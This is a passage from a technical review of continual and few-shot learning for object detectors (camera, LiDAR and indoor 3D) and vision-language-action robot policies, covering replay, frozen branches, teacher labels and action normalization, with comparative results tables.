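| DitHub | 46.4 | 49.2 | 46.5 | 54.4 |
| Kim and colleagues | 46.7 | 48.0 | 46.9 | 54.4 |

Training on a few examples can make a detector much worse. With one example per class, TFA lost more than half of the detector's AP on COCO. It also did worse on the 13 ODinW datasets it had just trained on than the original detector had done with only the class names. The two newer methods lost about one point on COCO but gained only one to two points on ODinW.

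Even a careful method can do worse with examples than without them. Grounding DINO scored 65.9 on the pistol dataset using only class names, while Kim and colleagues' method scored 59.5 after learning from ten examples per class. We can't tell from the final score whether the method learned the wrong thing from those examples or learned the right thing and then lost it while training on later datasets.

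DitHub, the 2025 system on which Kim and colleagues built, leaves the pretrained weights W frozen and adds a small correction for each class c:

W′ = W + B · A_c

Each class has its own small matrix A_c, and all classes share B. Freezing W does not by itself preserve the detector's old abilities, because the corrections still apply to every query, including queries for classes it never trained on. Kim and colleagues therefore add a penalty for moving A_c and B away from their values at the start of each dataset. The penalty resembles elastic weight consolidation with every parameter weighted equally, but it applies only to these small added matrices. A new class has no earlier knowledge to protect, so the penalty keeps its A_c near its random starting value, which keeps the correction small.

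An average over COCO can hide losses on particular classes. For the runs that used all the training data, Kim and colleagues split the 80 COCO classes into 21 that also occurred in ODinW and 59 that did not. DitHub gained 0.6 points on the first group and lost 1.0 on the second, while the new method gained 1.2 on the first and 0.8 on the second. They did not report this split for the few-shot runs, where it would be most useful. COCO contains mostly everyday objects, so a stable score doesn't rule out losses on rarer ones.

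Multimodal language models can write the coordinates of a box as text, which allows a different way to protect against forgetting. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026) had the model write several answers for each training image and rewarded the good ones. In their experiments, answers with equal rewards differed widely in how far they departed from what the previous version of the model would have written, and rewarding the ones that departed most made forgetting worse.

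Their method therefore adds a bonus of exp(−α · drift), where drift is the average difference in log probability per word fragment between the new model and the old one. With α = 1, a drift of 0.1 gives a bonus of 0.90, and a drift of 1 gives 0.37. If two answers place the scooter's box equally well, training favors the one that requires less change. Lou and colleagues report less forgetting in several kinds of task, including detection with classes added one at a time.

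The safest way to preserve old classes is to leave the detector's weights unchanged. Ruis, Burghouts and Kuijf (2025) do this in *Textual Inversion for Efficient Adaptation of Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors Without Forgetting* by teaching the detector GLIP a new word. A list of numbers represents the word, and it starts as a copy of the list for an existing word, such as "robot". Training adjusts only these numbers until the detector finds the object in about three example pictures. If the user leaves the new word out of the list of classes, the detector behaves exactly as before.

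On the 13 ODinW datasets, three examples per class raised average AP from 53.2 to 61.9. On a set of 37 cat and dog breeds, with boxes drawn only around the animals' heads, AP rose from 2.8 to 47.9.

Even with frozen weights, new words may compete with old ones, as prototypes do in a classifier. Ruis and colleagues tested this by adding the 43 classes from the other datasets to each dataset's class list. Average AP fell from 53.2 to 48.5 when the list used only original words, and to 48.8 when the added classes used learned words. The learned words therefore disturbed the old classes no more than original words did. Part of the drop came from correct detections counted as errors, because some pictures contain unlabeled objects, such as people in the raccoon dataset.

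With so few examples, labeling mistakes matter a great deal. One of the three-shot sets for shellfish had more crabs labeled as lobsters than correctly labeled crabs or lobsters, and one object labeled as a crab was a crab cake. Learning from the examples did not improve results on that dataset.

The choice of starting word also affects what the detector reports. Ruis and colleagues taught GLIP to find a small toy robot called Vector. When they started from the word "vector", the detector found the robot but also reported vector graphics. When they started from random numbers, it missed the robot in some unfamiliar kinds of picture. Starting from "robot" worked, but only when the method let the numbers change quickly during the first training steps. Otherwise, the detector kept reporting every robot.

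## Adding a class to a driving detector that uses laser scans

Many self-driving cars carry LiDAR as well as cameras. A LiDAR sensor sends out laser pulses in all directions and times their reflections to measure the distance to whatever each pulse hits. These measurements form a point cloud, a list of positions in space, usually without color. A detector draws 3D boxes around the objects in the point cloud, each with a position, a size and a heading. Measured distances are useful to a car that may have to brake, but a point cloud shows much less of an unfamiliar object than a photograph does.

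The number of laser points that hit an object depends mostly on its distance. Suppose a scanner's beams are 1 degree apart vertically and it fires every quarter of a degree horizontally. At 10 meters, neighboring points are about 17 centimeters apart vertically and 4 horizontally, so about 66 points hit a stroller 1 meter tall and half a meter wide. At 40 meters, both gaps are four times as large, and four points hit the same stroller. Anything standing in front of it reduces the number further.

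*Generalized Few-Shot 3D Object Detection of LiDAR Point Cloud for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes two more difficulties. Laser points record shape but not texture, so an adult, a police officer and a construction worker look nearly the same. Some classes also have very few examples. The nuScenes dataset, recorded in Boston and Singapore, contains 27,701 cars but only 26 police vehicles in 15 hours of driving. Collecting as many police vehicles as the dataset has cars would take around 15,000 hours.

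Pretraining helps less with laser scans than with photographs. Tan and Xiang (2024), in *Cross-Domain Few-Shot Incremental Learning for Point-Cloud Recognition*, note that point-cloud datasets are smaller than image datasets and lack comparably strong pretrained models. The resulting features vary a lot within a class and differ little between classes. This makes a new class harder to distinguish by its prototype, the average of its examples' features, so storing only that average works less well than it does with photographs. In their tests on single objects, a network trained on synthetic shapes did poorly on real scans when only its last layer could change.

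### One output branch per new class

Liu and colleagues started from CenterPoint, a standard LiDAR detector. It divides the space around the car into small blocks, computes features for them, and flattens these into a map seen from above. Several output branches then use this map, each handling one class or a few similar ones. Each branch predicts where the centers of objects are and estimates each object's size, heading and speed.

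Liu and colleagues used the ten usual nuScenes classes as base classes. For each new class, they added a small separate branch and trained it with everything else frozen. The car branch therefore receives the same features and computes the same output as before, even if the branch for a new class such as stroller performs badly.

Each new class had ten shots, where a shot is one physical object in all the scans in which it appears. In the official validation set, two police vehicles appear in 73 frames and eight strollers in 131. Ten shots could therefore mean a few hundred labeled boxes of only ten different objects. Liu and colleagues also labeled the base objects in these scans, which avoids the unlabeled-background problem of camera detectors.

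They had hoped to use the nine classes that nuScenes detection tests normally ignore, but only four were suitable: police vehicles, strollers, bicycle racks, and "pushable-pullable" objects such as wheeled garbage bins. Ambulances and wheelchairs had too few examples for a test. Animals and debris varied too much in shape, and most of the laser points from someone on a scooter or skateboard fall on the rider. The benchmark therefore leaves out several of the objects that make the problem important.

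The table shows the results of letting different parts of the detector change. A detection counts as correct if its center is within a set distance of the true center, and the score is an average over distance limits from 0.5 to 4 meters.

| Parts that could change | Base mAP | Novel mAP |
|---|---|---|
| None (before the new classes) | 73.3 | – |
| Everything | 51.4 | 12.8 |
| Features and new branches, old branches frozen | 13.4 | 10.1 |
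| Last shared layer and new branches | 68.6 | 5.4 |
| New branches only | 70.8 | 5.9 |
| New branches only, with a special loss | 70.8 | 6.7 |

Forgetting was worst when the old branches were frozen but the features could still change. The old branches had learned to use the features from base training and could not adjust to the changed ones. So freezing the old branches protects the old classes only if everything before those branches is frozen too.

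Even with all the old parts frozen, base mAP fell by 2.5 points. Liu and colleagues explain that objects with few laser points, which the detector used to label as base classes, can now also get a novel label. These extra labels can't change what the car branch computes, so the drop must arise outside the frozen parts, perhaps when the detector combines the branches' boxes. False stroller boxes could push out some correct car boxes because each scene is limited to 500 boxes, but the paper does not test this.

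Separate branches, like camera detectors that learn classes in different sessions, never learn to compare the classes in one branch with those in another. A shopping cart might get a pedestrian box from one branch and a pushable-pullable box from another. Sharing branches still worked worse, with a novel mAP of 2.1 when the new classes joined existing branches for similar objects and 2.6 when all four shared one new branch.

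The special loss limits the influence of the huge amount of background. Suppose a scan has one stroller and 10,000 positions without one, and the new branch responds noticeably at 20 of the empty positions. Each ordinary empty position gets a weight of 1/10,001, so together they count about as much as one example. Each of the 20 false alarms gets a weight of 20/21. The special loss raised novel mAP from 5.9 to 6.7, but the gain depends on the threshold for a noticeable response. Three of the four other thresholds Liu and colleagues tried gave lower scores than the standard loss.

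An mAP of 6.7 on the new classes is too low to rely on, especially since the test was easier than real driving. It covered new classes only out to 30 to 50 meters, and the objects that Liu and colleagues added to the test set were mostly in clear view. The detector averaged 52.5 over all 14 classes, about the same as the 52.4 it would have averaged if it had kept its mAP of 73.3 on the ten base classes and never found a new object.

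Freezing the features explains part of the weak result, since training the whole detector nearly doubled mAP on the novel classes. But mAP still reached only 12.8, even with no effort to protect the base classes, so ten objects per class were probably too few for this detector whether or not the features were frozen.

### New classes in a new place

A car that moves to another country encounters new kinds of vehicles, and familiar objects look different. It may also carry a different scanner. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *From Dataset to Real-world*, tested new classes and changed conditions together, which they call generalized cross-domain few-shot learning. The detector first trains on one large dataset. It then gets five labeled objects per class from another dataset, for both the common classes it already knows and novel ones.

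Two of the tests moved a detector from nuScenes or the Waymo dataset to KITTI, which was recorded in Karlsruhe, Germany. The third moved one from KITTI to A2D2, whose scans were made with 16 laser beams instead of 64. The common classes were cars, pedestrians and trucks. The novel classes were vans, trams, cyclists and sitting people in KITTI, and buses, bicycles and utility vehicles in A2D2.

Their method relies heavily on camera images. Grounding DINO, the detector that finds objects by name, searches the photograph that matches the laser scan, and a second pretrained model outlines what it finds. The method then collects the laser points inside each outline and fits a box of typical size around them. Lasers hit only the near side of a car, so the average of the points lies closer to the scanner than the car's center does. For vehicles, the method therefore places the box so that the points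 lie on its near faces. For people and bicycles, whose points are spread more evenly, it centers the box on the points.

The method also learns one prototype per class and uses the prototypes to adjust the features of each candidate object. These are the results with one of the two detectors they tested, in mAP:

| Method, 5 objects per class | nuScenes to KITTI, common / novel | Waymo to KITTI, common / novel | KITTI to A2D2, common / novel |
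|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 12.8 / 5.5 | 23.1 / 12.5 | 5.1 / 0.7 |
| Separate branches, after Liu and colleagues | 12.8 / 1.2 | 22.7 / 1.3 | 4.4 / 0.2 |
| Li and colleagues | 16.0 / 11.7 | 25.4 / 17.8 | 7.8 / 5.2 |

Most of the improvement on novel classes came from the camera images. In the move from nuScenes to KITTI, adding the camera part to plain fine-tuning raised novel mAP from 5.5 to 11.2, while adding only the prototypes raised it to 8.1. This fits the point about pretraining, because the image models had learned from far more data than any LiDAR detector.

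Separate branches hardly learned the novel classes. Li and colleagues argue that each new branch has to learn shapes from scratch and can't use what the detector has already learned about cars or pedestrians. No code was public for the 2023 design, so they rebuilt it from its description, and some of the failure may come from their version.

However, freezing had a large advantage on pedestrians that the averages don't show. After the move from Waymo to KITTI, the detector with separate branches scored 42.8 on pedestrians, compared with 11.8 for plain fine-tuning, 15.1 for Li and colleagues' method, and 40.5 for a detector trained on all of KITTI. Training on five examples per class apparently harmed pedestrian detection more than the change of city and scanner did. The result was reversed for cars, where separate branches scored 22.0 and the new method scored 57.4. A predicted box must fit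 a car more tightly to count as correct, so a frozen detector probably loses more accuracy on cars if local ones differ in size.

More examples helped a great deal. In the move from nuScenes to KITTI, Li and colleagues varied the number of objects per class:

| Objects per class | Common mAP | Novel mAP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 16.0 | 11.7 |
| 10 | 23.6 | 12.2 |
| 40 | 32.1 | 21.6 |
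| All of KITTI | 41.3 | 18.4 |

With 40 objects per class, the method did better on novel classes than a standard detector trained on the full training set. But the standard detector used no photographs, and the full training set is very uneven across classes, with only 56 sitting people.

This study does not measure forgetting in the usual sense. The common-class scores come only from the new environment, and Li and colleagues did not test the detectors on nuScenes or Waymo after adapting them. That test would be needed for a car that regularly drives between two cities.

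### A frozen teacher, with thousands of examples

The next two studies use all the labeled objects of each new class, so they are not few-shot. *CL3DOD* (Khan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested adding classes on two driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. The number of labeled boxes per new class ranged from 488 for trucks in KITTI to 185,847 for pedestrians in nuScenes.

Each session provides labels for its new classes only, which brings back the unlabeled-background problem. CL3DOD, the method named in the title, counters it in three ways:

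- A frozen copy of the previous detector, the teacher, labels old objects in the new session's scans. Training uses its confident detections as if they were human labels, except where they overlap heavily with a labeled new object.
- For the same candidate objects, the new detector's scores for old classes must stay close to the teacher's.
- A running average of the new detector's own weights provides a steadier version of it, and the two must agree on where objects are, how large they are and what they are.

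The second step requires the teacher's and student's queries to match. The detector, Uni3DETR, uses a few hundred queries per scan, each of which can report one object. Some queries start from points sampled from the scan. If the teacher and student sampled separately, query 17 might start on a car in one and a wall in the other, so CL3DOD gives both the same points. It also subtracts each query's average score before comparing the two models. If the teacher gives car, trailer and construction vehicle scores of 3, 1 and −1, and the student gives 4, 2 and 0, both sets become 2, 0 and −2. The student gets no penalty, because only the differences between the old classes' scores count.

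On nuScenes, the ten classes arrived in three sessions: cars, trailers and construction vehicles; then buses, trucks and pedestrians; then motorcycles, bicycles, traffic cones and barriers. These are the scores after the last session:

| Method | Session 1 classes | Session 2 classes | Session 3 classes | Average forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 42.4 | 52.4 |
| Old parts frozen, new classification layer | 15.5 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 26.4 |
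| CL3DOD | 43.9 | 66.7 | 55.7 | 2.3 |
| Training on all classes together | 50.5 | 71.7 | 64.3 | – |

CL3DOD forgot very little, but it learned each new set of classes less well than joint training did, and the gap grew. Right after session 2, it was 2.9 points behind the joint detector on the new classes. After session 3, it was 8.6 points behind, with the largest gap on bicycles, where it scored 36.3 compared with 51.5 for joint training. The paper's intransigence measure, which averages the gap over all sessions, including the first, is 5.3 points.

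The frozen detector's performance on a new class depended heavily on how similar that class was to the old ones. After session 2, it scored 38.3 on trucks, which resemble the cars and trailers it was trained on, but 0.8 on pedestrians. Its queries had probably learned to ignore person-shaped objects, and a new classification layer can't label an object that no query detects.

After session 2, this detector still scored 46.1 on the first three classes, almost the same as before. But after session 3 it scored only 15.5 on them, although the parameters for those classes had not changed. Khan and colleagues do not explain the drop. If the new layer gave high scores to everything, a plausible cause is competition for places in the limited list of final detections, as it was with CenterPoint.

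On KITTI, CL3DOD protected old classes less well. Adding vans and trucks to cars, pedestrians and cyclists lowered its score on the original three classes from 79.0 to 66.2, while the frozen detector kept 80.3. CL3DOD scored 53.7 on vans against the frozen detector's 24.0, but no method learned trucks properly. The frozen detector had the higher overall score, 53.0 against 51.0. CL3DOD's pedestrian score fell from 66.5 to 53.6, which seems a poor exchange for better van detection, since a self-driving car could treat an unknown van as an ordinary vehicle.

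The teacher's labels accounted for most of the method's performance. On nuScenes, the labels alone gave an overall score of 57.6, slightly above the full method's 57.3 after session 2. On KITTI, adding the other two parts raised the overall score from 47.6 to 51.0. When Khan and colleagues increased the confidence required for the teacher's labels on KITTI from 0.55 to 0.65, scores rose by 4.3 points on the old classes and fell by 8.3 on the new ones.

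The test is also somewhat favorable to the teacher, because the same scans may appear in every session with different labels. The teacher may therefore label cars in the same scans it learned from, and it would probably make more mistakes in scans from a new city. Updating the detector is also slow. Training took about two days on KITTI and four on nuScenes, with four data-center graphics cards.

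### Ten sessions in a row

A teacher's mistakes compound over many sessions, because each new detector becomes the next teacher. If each detector finds 90% of the old objects its teacher found, 81% remain after two additions and only 39% after nine. *Breaking the Model Forgetting Cycle in Long-Incremental 3D Object Detection* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on scans of rooms. It split the 40 object classes of SUN RGB-D, a collection of depth-camera images, into three, five or ten sessions, starting with the most common objects. Each session again used all the labels for its classes.

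SDCoT++, an earlier method based on teacher labels, ended at 22.9 mAP with three sessions, 14.3 with five and 8.5 with ten. Training on all classes together gave 33.3 mAP. The teacher's labels got worse as the detector's accuracy fell, so each session made the next one harder.

Qian and colleagues break this cycle by storing a tenth of the training scenes with their original human labels. Their method, LDMR, pauses several times during each session to check which objects in the stored scenes the detector no longer finds. Scenes with many such objects appear more often in training. When the session ends, LDMR updates the stored set, giving priority to scenes that the detector can still learn from and that differ from those already kept.

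After ten sessions, LDMR scored 19.4 mAP. SDCoT++ with randomly chosen stored scenes scored 15.5, so about two thirds of LDMR's improvement over plain SDCoT++ came from having some correct old labels. This is probably the more useful finding for a car maker, which can easily store old scans. But there is no comparable ten-session result on driving data here, and the usual nuScenes detection test has only ten classes.

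### A few examples in a room

The closest few-shot counterpart in robotics is FI3Det, which Zhu, Qian and colleagues (2026) describe in *Few-Shot Incremental 3D Object Detection in Dynamic Indoor Environments*. It learns each new class from one or five labeled samples in 3D scans of rooms, and the researchers tested it on both old and new classes.

FI3Det prepares for new classes during base training, somewhat as Incremental-DETR does for photographs. A room scan used to train the detector on beds and chairs may also show a sink that nobody labeled. Pretrained image models find such objects in the matching photographs, and the method projects the objects' outlines into the scan to get rough 3D boxes. The detector then learns to find these unlabeled objects and to reproduce the image models' features for them.

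Because the rough boxes contain errors, the method gives more weight to points near a box's center and to boxes whose features agree with one another. To measure this agreement, it scales each feature list in a box to length 1, averages the lists, and uses the length of the average as the box's weight. The weight is 1 if all the lists point the same way, and 0.71 if half point in one direction and half at right angles to it, as might happen when a box covers part of a sink and part of a wall.

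When a new class arrives, FI3Det stores two prototypes for it, one from the features learned from images and one from the 3D shape. A small network weights the two prototypes for each object. The detector no longer needs the image models at this stage.

The researchers taught a detector nine classes from ScanNet, a collection of room scans, and then added nine more at once:

| Method | Base mAP, 1 shot | Novel mAP, 1 shot | Base mAP, 5 shots | Novel mAP, 5 shots |
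|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes only | 72.8 | 6.5 | 72.8 | 7.1 |
| Incremental-DETR, adapted to 3D | 65.8 | 6.0 | 67.1 | 13.8 |
| SDCoT++ | 35.9 | 1.4 | 28.3 | 7.8 |
| FI3Det | 72.3 | 30.8 | 72.3 | 30.2 |

SDCoT++ lost half or more of its base accuracy, so a method that works tolerably with full labels can fail badly with one or five samples. FI3Det kept nearly all of its base accuracy and learned much more than the other methods. Increasing the samples from one to five did not improve its results in this test, but raised its novel mAP from 15.3 to 26.8 on SUN RGB-D. According to the supplement to *Few-Shot Incremental 3D Object Detection in Dynamic Indoor Environments*, a simplified version trained on all the labeled examples of the nine new ScanNet classes reached 71.9, so five samples still worked much less well than full labels.

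These scores are not comparable with those from driving. A predicted box needs to overlap the true one by only 25%, and indoor scans contain no small, distant objects such as a stroller 40 meters away. The "new" objects were also present, without labels, in the scans used for base training, so Zhu and colleagues assume that the robot has already explored its surroundings before anyone teaches it a new class. That assumption is reasonable for a home robot learning to detect its owner's sink, but less so for a car that encounters a tuk-tuk for the first time. They leave outdoor driving to future work.

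## Teaching a general robot policy new tasks in sequence

A detector can locate a mug, but a robot needs a policy to pick it up. Many recent general-purpose policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Their developers start with a model trained on images and text from the internet, which already connects the word "mug" with pictures of mugs. They then train it further on recorded demonstrations from various robots. The VLA takes in camera images, the robot's joint positions and a written instruction, and outputs a short series of movements. The robot carries these out, and the VLA then uses new images to produce the next series.

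Much of this research uses two VLAs, Pi0 from Physical Intelligence and GR00T N1.5 from Nvidia, each with about three billion weights. Both have a vision-language part that interprets the images and the instruction, and an action head that produces the movements. The action head starts from random numbers and turns them into a movement in several steps, predicting at each step how the numbers should change. To teach a VLA a new task, a person usually steers the robot through it many times, and training adjusts the weights until the predictions match the recorded movements. All tasks share one action head, so the policy can tell them apart only by the instruction and the images.

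### Ten groceries, one after another

The usual test of retention is LIBERO, a simulated benchmark from Liu and colleagues. A policy trains on 50 demonstrations of one task, then on 50 of the next, and can revisit only the earlier demonstrations that the method stores. The benchmark groups its tasks into suites. In the goal suite, the robot must do different things with the same objects in the same places. In the spatial suite, it must choose between two identical bowls by their positions. Another suite has ten longer tasks in more varied scenes.

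The object suite is the closest match to learning new objects. The robot learns to put alphabet soup in a basket, then barbecue sauce, then butter, and so on. Each task adds an object the robot must recognize and grip, while the movement stays much the same. When Liu and colleagues trained a small policy from scratch on this suite in 2023, its success rate on earlier tasks fell by an average of 76 percentage points. Replay reduced the drop to 43 points.

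*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, from March 2026, repeated the test with Pi0, GR00T and three small policies, using a filtered version of the 50 demonstrations per task. After each task, the researchers stored 1,000 random frames with the matching robot movements, about 20% of the task's data, and drew half of every later training batch from these frames. Pi0 and GR00T forgot little. Averaged over four suites, their negative backward transfer (NBT, the average drop in performance on earlier tasks) was −0.016 and 0.027 respectively, compared with 0.245 for a small transformer policy.

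These results depend on the stored frames, as the NBT scores on the object suite show:

| Policy | No replay | 10 frames per task (0.2%) | 100 frames (2%) | 1,000 frames (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pi0 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Small diffusion policy | – | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Small transformer policy | – | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.13 |

With 1,000 frames per task, even the small diffusion policy, which has about 26 million weights, hardly forgot anything on this suite. The VLAs' advantage is clearest at 100 frames, but with ten frames they forgot most of what they had learned. The small transformer seems to have forgotten less with ten frames only because its success rate started lower, at 63% right after learning a task, compared with 96% for GR00T.

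With 2% replay, NBT averaged 0.12 for Pi0 and 0.18 for GR00T across the object, spatial and goal suites. On the longer, more varied tasks, it was 0.23 for Pi0 and 0.53 for GR00T. Only Pi0's result on the object suite differed from zero by no more than the variation between training runs. The paper's results section, which gives NBT as around 0.1 to 0.2, is therefore more accurate than its introduction, which describes forgetting as often zero.

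*Compatibility-Conditioned Policy Preservation for Continual Vision-Language-Action Learning* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the same procedure with Pi0 and 1% replay. The average loss was 15 points on the goal suite and 27 on the longer tasks. A small replay store therefore helps a great deal, but claims of no forgetting require one closer to 20%.

GR00T's result without replay also shows that freezing part of a model may not prevent forgetting. In these experiments, its vision and language parts were frozen and only the action head could change, yet it lost 75 points on the object suite, slightly more than Pi0, whose vision encoder could change. A robot can therefore forget how to put the soup can in the basket even if it still recognizes the can.

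### Pretraining, size and quick recovery

To find out what pretraining contributes, the researchers trained Pi0's architecture from three starting points. These are averages over the object, spatial and goal suites, with 1,000 stored frames per task:

| Starting point | Success right after learning | NBT |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on images, text and robot data | 86% | −0.03 |
| Pretrained on images and text only | 90% | 0.02 |
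| Random weights | 66% | −0.04 |

Pretraining made the policy much better at learning new tasks. But with this much replay, even the version that started from random weights did not forget, so pretraining cannot be the only reason the VLAs forget so little. Size probably matters too. The researchers trained versions of different sizes from scratch, and NBT fell from 0.11 for the smallest to −0.05 for the largest. They did not report success rates for these versions, so some of the difference could come from how well each one initially learned the tasks.

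Pretraining helped more with retention when fewer frames were stored for replay. With only ten frames per task, all three versions forgot, but the one pretrained on robot data forgot least and could still partly perform some early tasks. Robot data brought no visible benefit with 1,000 frames, so it seems to be useful mainly when there is little replay.

A policy that now fails an earlier task may also be able to relearn it quickly. The researchers taught Pi0 a task, then the next one, and then retrained it on the earlier task. The retraining started with the vision-language part as it was after the later task. On the object suite, Pi0 regained its best success rate in about 7% of its original training steps, while the small transformer needed 180% of its own. The researchers conclude that Pi0 had kept much of the knowledge even though it could no longer perform the task.

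Pretraining alone can't explain this speed, because Pi0 was already pretrained when it first learned the task. But relearning used all the demonstrations for the old task, so it requires keeping them. The experiment also added only one task before retraining, and recovery might be slower after nine tasks.

To locate the forgetting, the researchers joined the action head saved just after one task with the vision-language part saved after the next task, then did the reverse. The newer vision-language part caused the larger drop in performance in all four suites. The newer action head caused little forgetting on the object suite, as expected, because its tasks all need nearly the same movement. This test used Pi0, but GR00T's large losses with a frozen vision-language part show that the action head can also be the main source of forgetting.

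### Ten tasks on real arms

In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues published a test on two physical robot arms, using Pi0.5, a successor to Pi0. The test has five tasks for one arm and five that need both, such as folding a T-shirt or putting bread in a pot. The researchers recorded 500 demonstrations for each single-arm task and 300 for each two-arm task, so this is not few-shot learning.

The table shows the scores out of 100 on the single-arm tasks, with partial credit for completed steps. The scores for the last two methods were measured after the fifth task.

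| Task, in order of learning | Trained separately | All tasks together | One after another | One after another, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls | 100.0 | 97.5 | 20.0 | 100.0 |
| Hang cup | 97.5 | 95.0 | 0.0 | 95.0 |
| Press button | 100.0 | 33.3 | 20.0 | 100.0 |
| Fold towel | 52.0 | 92.0 | 32.0 | 96.0 |
| Push box | 85.0 | 95.0 | 85.0 | 95.0 |
| Average | 86.9 | 82.6 | 31.4 | 97.2 |

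The two-arm tasks gave a similar result, averaging 38.3 without replay and 97.2 with it. Zhu and colleagues emphasize that replay also beat joint training on all tasks with the same number of updates. In the single-arm sequence, most of that advantage comes from the button task. Without that task, joint training averages 94.9 and replay 96.5. The advantage is more convincing for the two-arm tasks, where replay did better on all five.

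Replay could work with surprisingly little stored data. In the main experiment, the store held at most 100 complete demonstrations, shared among the old tasks, so each had 25 while the robot learned the fifth task. Zhu and colleagues then tried smaller stores, which by their formula held either two demonstrations or one per old task at that point. With two, backward transfer was +0.25, so the robot forgot nothing on average. With one, it lost 9 points, compared with 81 without replay.

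They label these smaller stores 2% and 0.2%, the same percentages as in the March study, but the amounts differ. In LIBERO, 0.2% meant ten separate frames. On the real arms, it meant a whole demonstration, and even ten seconds of recording at 30 frames per second contains 300 frames. Percentages from different studies therefore don't reliably show how much a robot needs to store. These results also show only that a few demonstrations can preserve an old task, since the robot still learned each new task from hundreds.

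How often training used the store mattered as well. The table shows the effect of drawing different shares of training batches from the old demonstrations, with the large store:

| Share of batches from old tasks | Backward transfer |
|---|---|
| 5% | −21.1 |
| 10% | −8.8 |
| 20% | +1.5 |
| 50% | +8.7 |

The robot did worse when it rarely trained on a large store of old demonstrations than when it regularly trained on a single demonstration per task. When 50% of updates were on old tasks, performance on those tasks kept improving, but the robot learned new ones less well. A larger share also takes more training, because Zhu and colleagues kept the number of updates on the new task at 4,000. The total rises to 5,000 updates with a 20% share and 8,000 with a 50% share.

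Zhu and colleagues also taught all ten tasks in one sequence, alternating between one arm and two. With 20% replay, learning a single-arm task made the policy worse at the two-arm ones. They explain that one arm stays still in all the new demonstrations, so training suppresses its movements. They raised the share of replay to 30% and sampled two-arm demonstrations twice as often as single-arm ones. With these changes, performance had dropped by an average of only 2.7 points at the end of the sequence. They tuned these settings on the same ten tasks, so another sequence might need different ones.

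### How far to trust the simulated results

Zhu and colleagues give three reasons why simulated tests may underestimate forgetting. One is that LIBERO has little variety, since the robot and its controls stay the same and the tasks within a suite can be very similar. The March study supports this objection, because its VLAs forgot more on the longer, more varied tasks when the store was small. This is a good reason not to rely on 100 frames per task in a real kitchen.

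It weakens the case for replay much less, because replay worked just as well on the physical arms. Zhu and colleagues write that their robot forgot more than simulated studies had reported, but the losses without replay were about the same size. The simulated VLAs lost 70 and 75 points on the object suite, while the physical robot lost 81 points on the single-arm tasks and 69 on the two-arm ones, though the scoring rules differ somewhat.

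Their second concern, overlap with the pretraining data, could explain some of the advantage of robot pretraining when there is little replay. It can't explain the main result with 1,000 frames, because the version of Pi0 pretrained only on images and text learned and retained the tasks about as well as the version pretrained on robot data. Zhu and colleagues also do not show that LIBERO was in the training data of Pi0 or GR00T.

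Their remaining objection is that earlier studies scaled the robot's movements to a range calculated partly from future tasks. This leak does not explain why replay works, since the researchers had no reason to scale runs with replay differently from runs without it. But the leak could make every policy look better at learning and retaining tasks than it would be in actual use, and later work on the same arms shows that scaling can matter a great deal.

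### Choosing the scale of movements in advance

To scale a joint's movements, developers usually take the 1st and 99th percentiles of its recorded movements as the low and high values. A movement a then becomes

scaled a = 2 · (a − low) / (high − low) − 1

so that most values fall between −1 and 1. Suppose a joint turns by −0.1 to 0.1 radians per step in the first task, and a later task needs a turn of 0.3. On the first task's scale, this becomes 3, far outside the range the network has learned to produce. If the developers widen the range to −0.3 to 0.3, the new movement becomes 1. But an output of 1, which used to turn the joint by 0.1 radians, now turns it by 0.3. The robot would overshoot in its old task even if no weight had changed.

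Hong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FAN*, compared five ways of setting the range. They used Pi0.5, replay and the ten real-arm tasks from the May study, and taught each group of five tasks in two different orders. The paper does not give the number of demonstrations per task. Each score comes from ten attempts, and the table shows the final averages:

| Source of the range | One arm, May order | One arm, new order | Two arms, May order | Two arms, new order |
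|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each task's own data | 74.2 | 78.5 | 53.0 | 42.3 |
| First task, then fixed | 97.2 | 45.7 | 97.2 | 68.0 |
| Own data in training, first task in use | 51.3 | 22.0 | 17.3 | 13.0 |
| Recalculated after each task | 73.7 | 73.0 | 56.8 | 32.5 |
| Eight separate recordings, then fixed | 98.4 | 94.4 | 95.7 | 92.7 |

Zhu and colleagues had set the scale from the range of movement in the first task, so their score depended on which task came first. They scored 97.2 when the first task was stacking bowls, which involves enough varied movement to give a useful range. When pressing a button came first instead, the average fell to 45.7, because the robot failed to learn the later tasks properly when their movements were too large for the scale. It still did not forget earlier tasks, with a backward transfer of 0.1.

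The best method, foresight action normalization (FAN), uses eight recordings made before the first task. A person steers the arms through general movements such as reaching, grasping, pushing and rotating, in different parts of the workspace. The recordings contain none of the objects or instructions from the later tasks. The developers calculate the range from these recordings and never change it.

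Using a very wide range instead is risky. When Hong and colleagues made the range 2.5 times as wide, the average fell by about 24 points in both of the new task orders. A wider range turns small errors in the network's output into larger errors in the arm's movements.

This makes the leak in the simulated tests look less serious. Calculating the range from future tasks gives a policy an unfair advantage, but a manufacturer could get much the same advantage by making a few recordings at the factory. The main uncertainty is whether eight recordings would cover the tasks owners later ask for. Hong and colleagues chose both the recordings and the tasks, and they tested the method on only one kind of arm.

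### When an old instruction starts a newer task

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expert Replay*, found that a robot that fails a task may have competently carried out the wrong one, which a success rate doesn't show. They taught a VLA to put a bowl on a stove and then to put it on a cabinet, using LIBERO's goal suite and 100 stored frames for the first task. Before the second task, the robot succeeded on the stove task in 43 of 50 trials in one training run and 39 of 50 in another. Afterwards, when told to use the stove, it put the bowl on the cabinet in 47 and 49 of 50 trials. Chen and colleagues call this instruction takeover.

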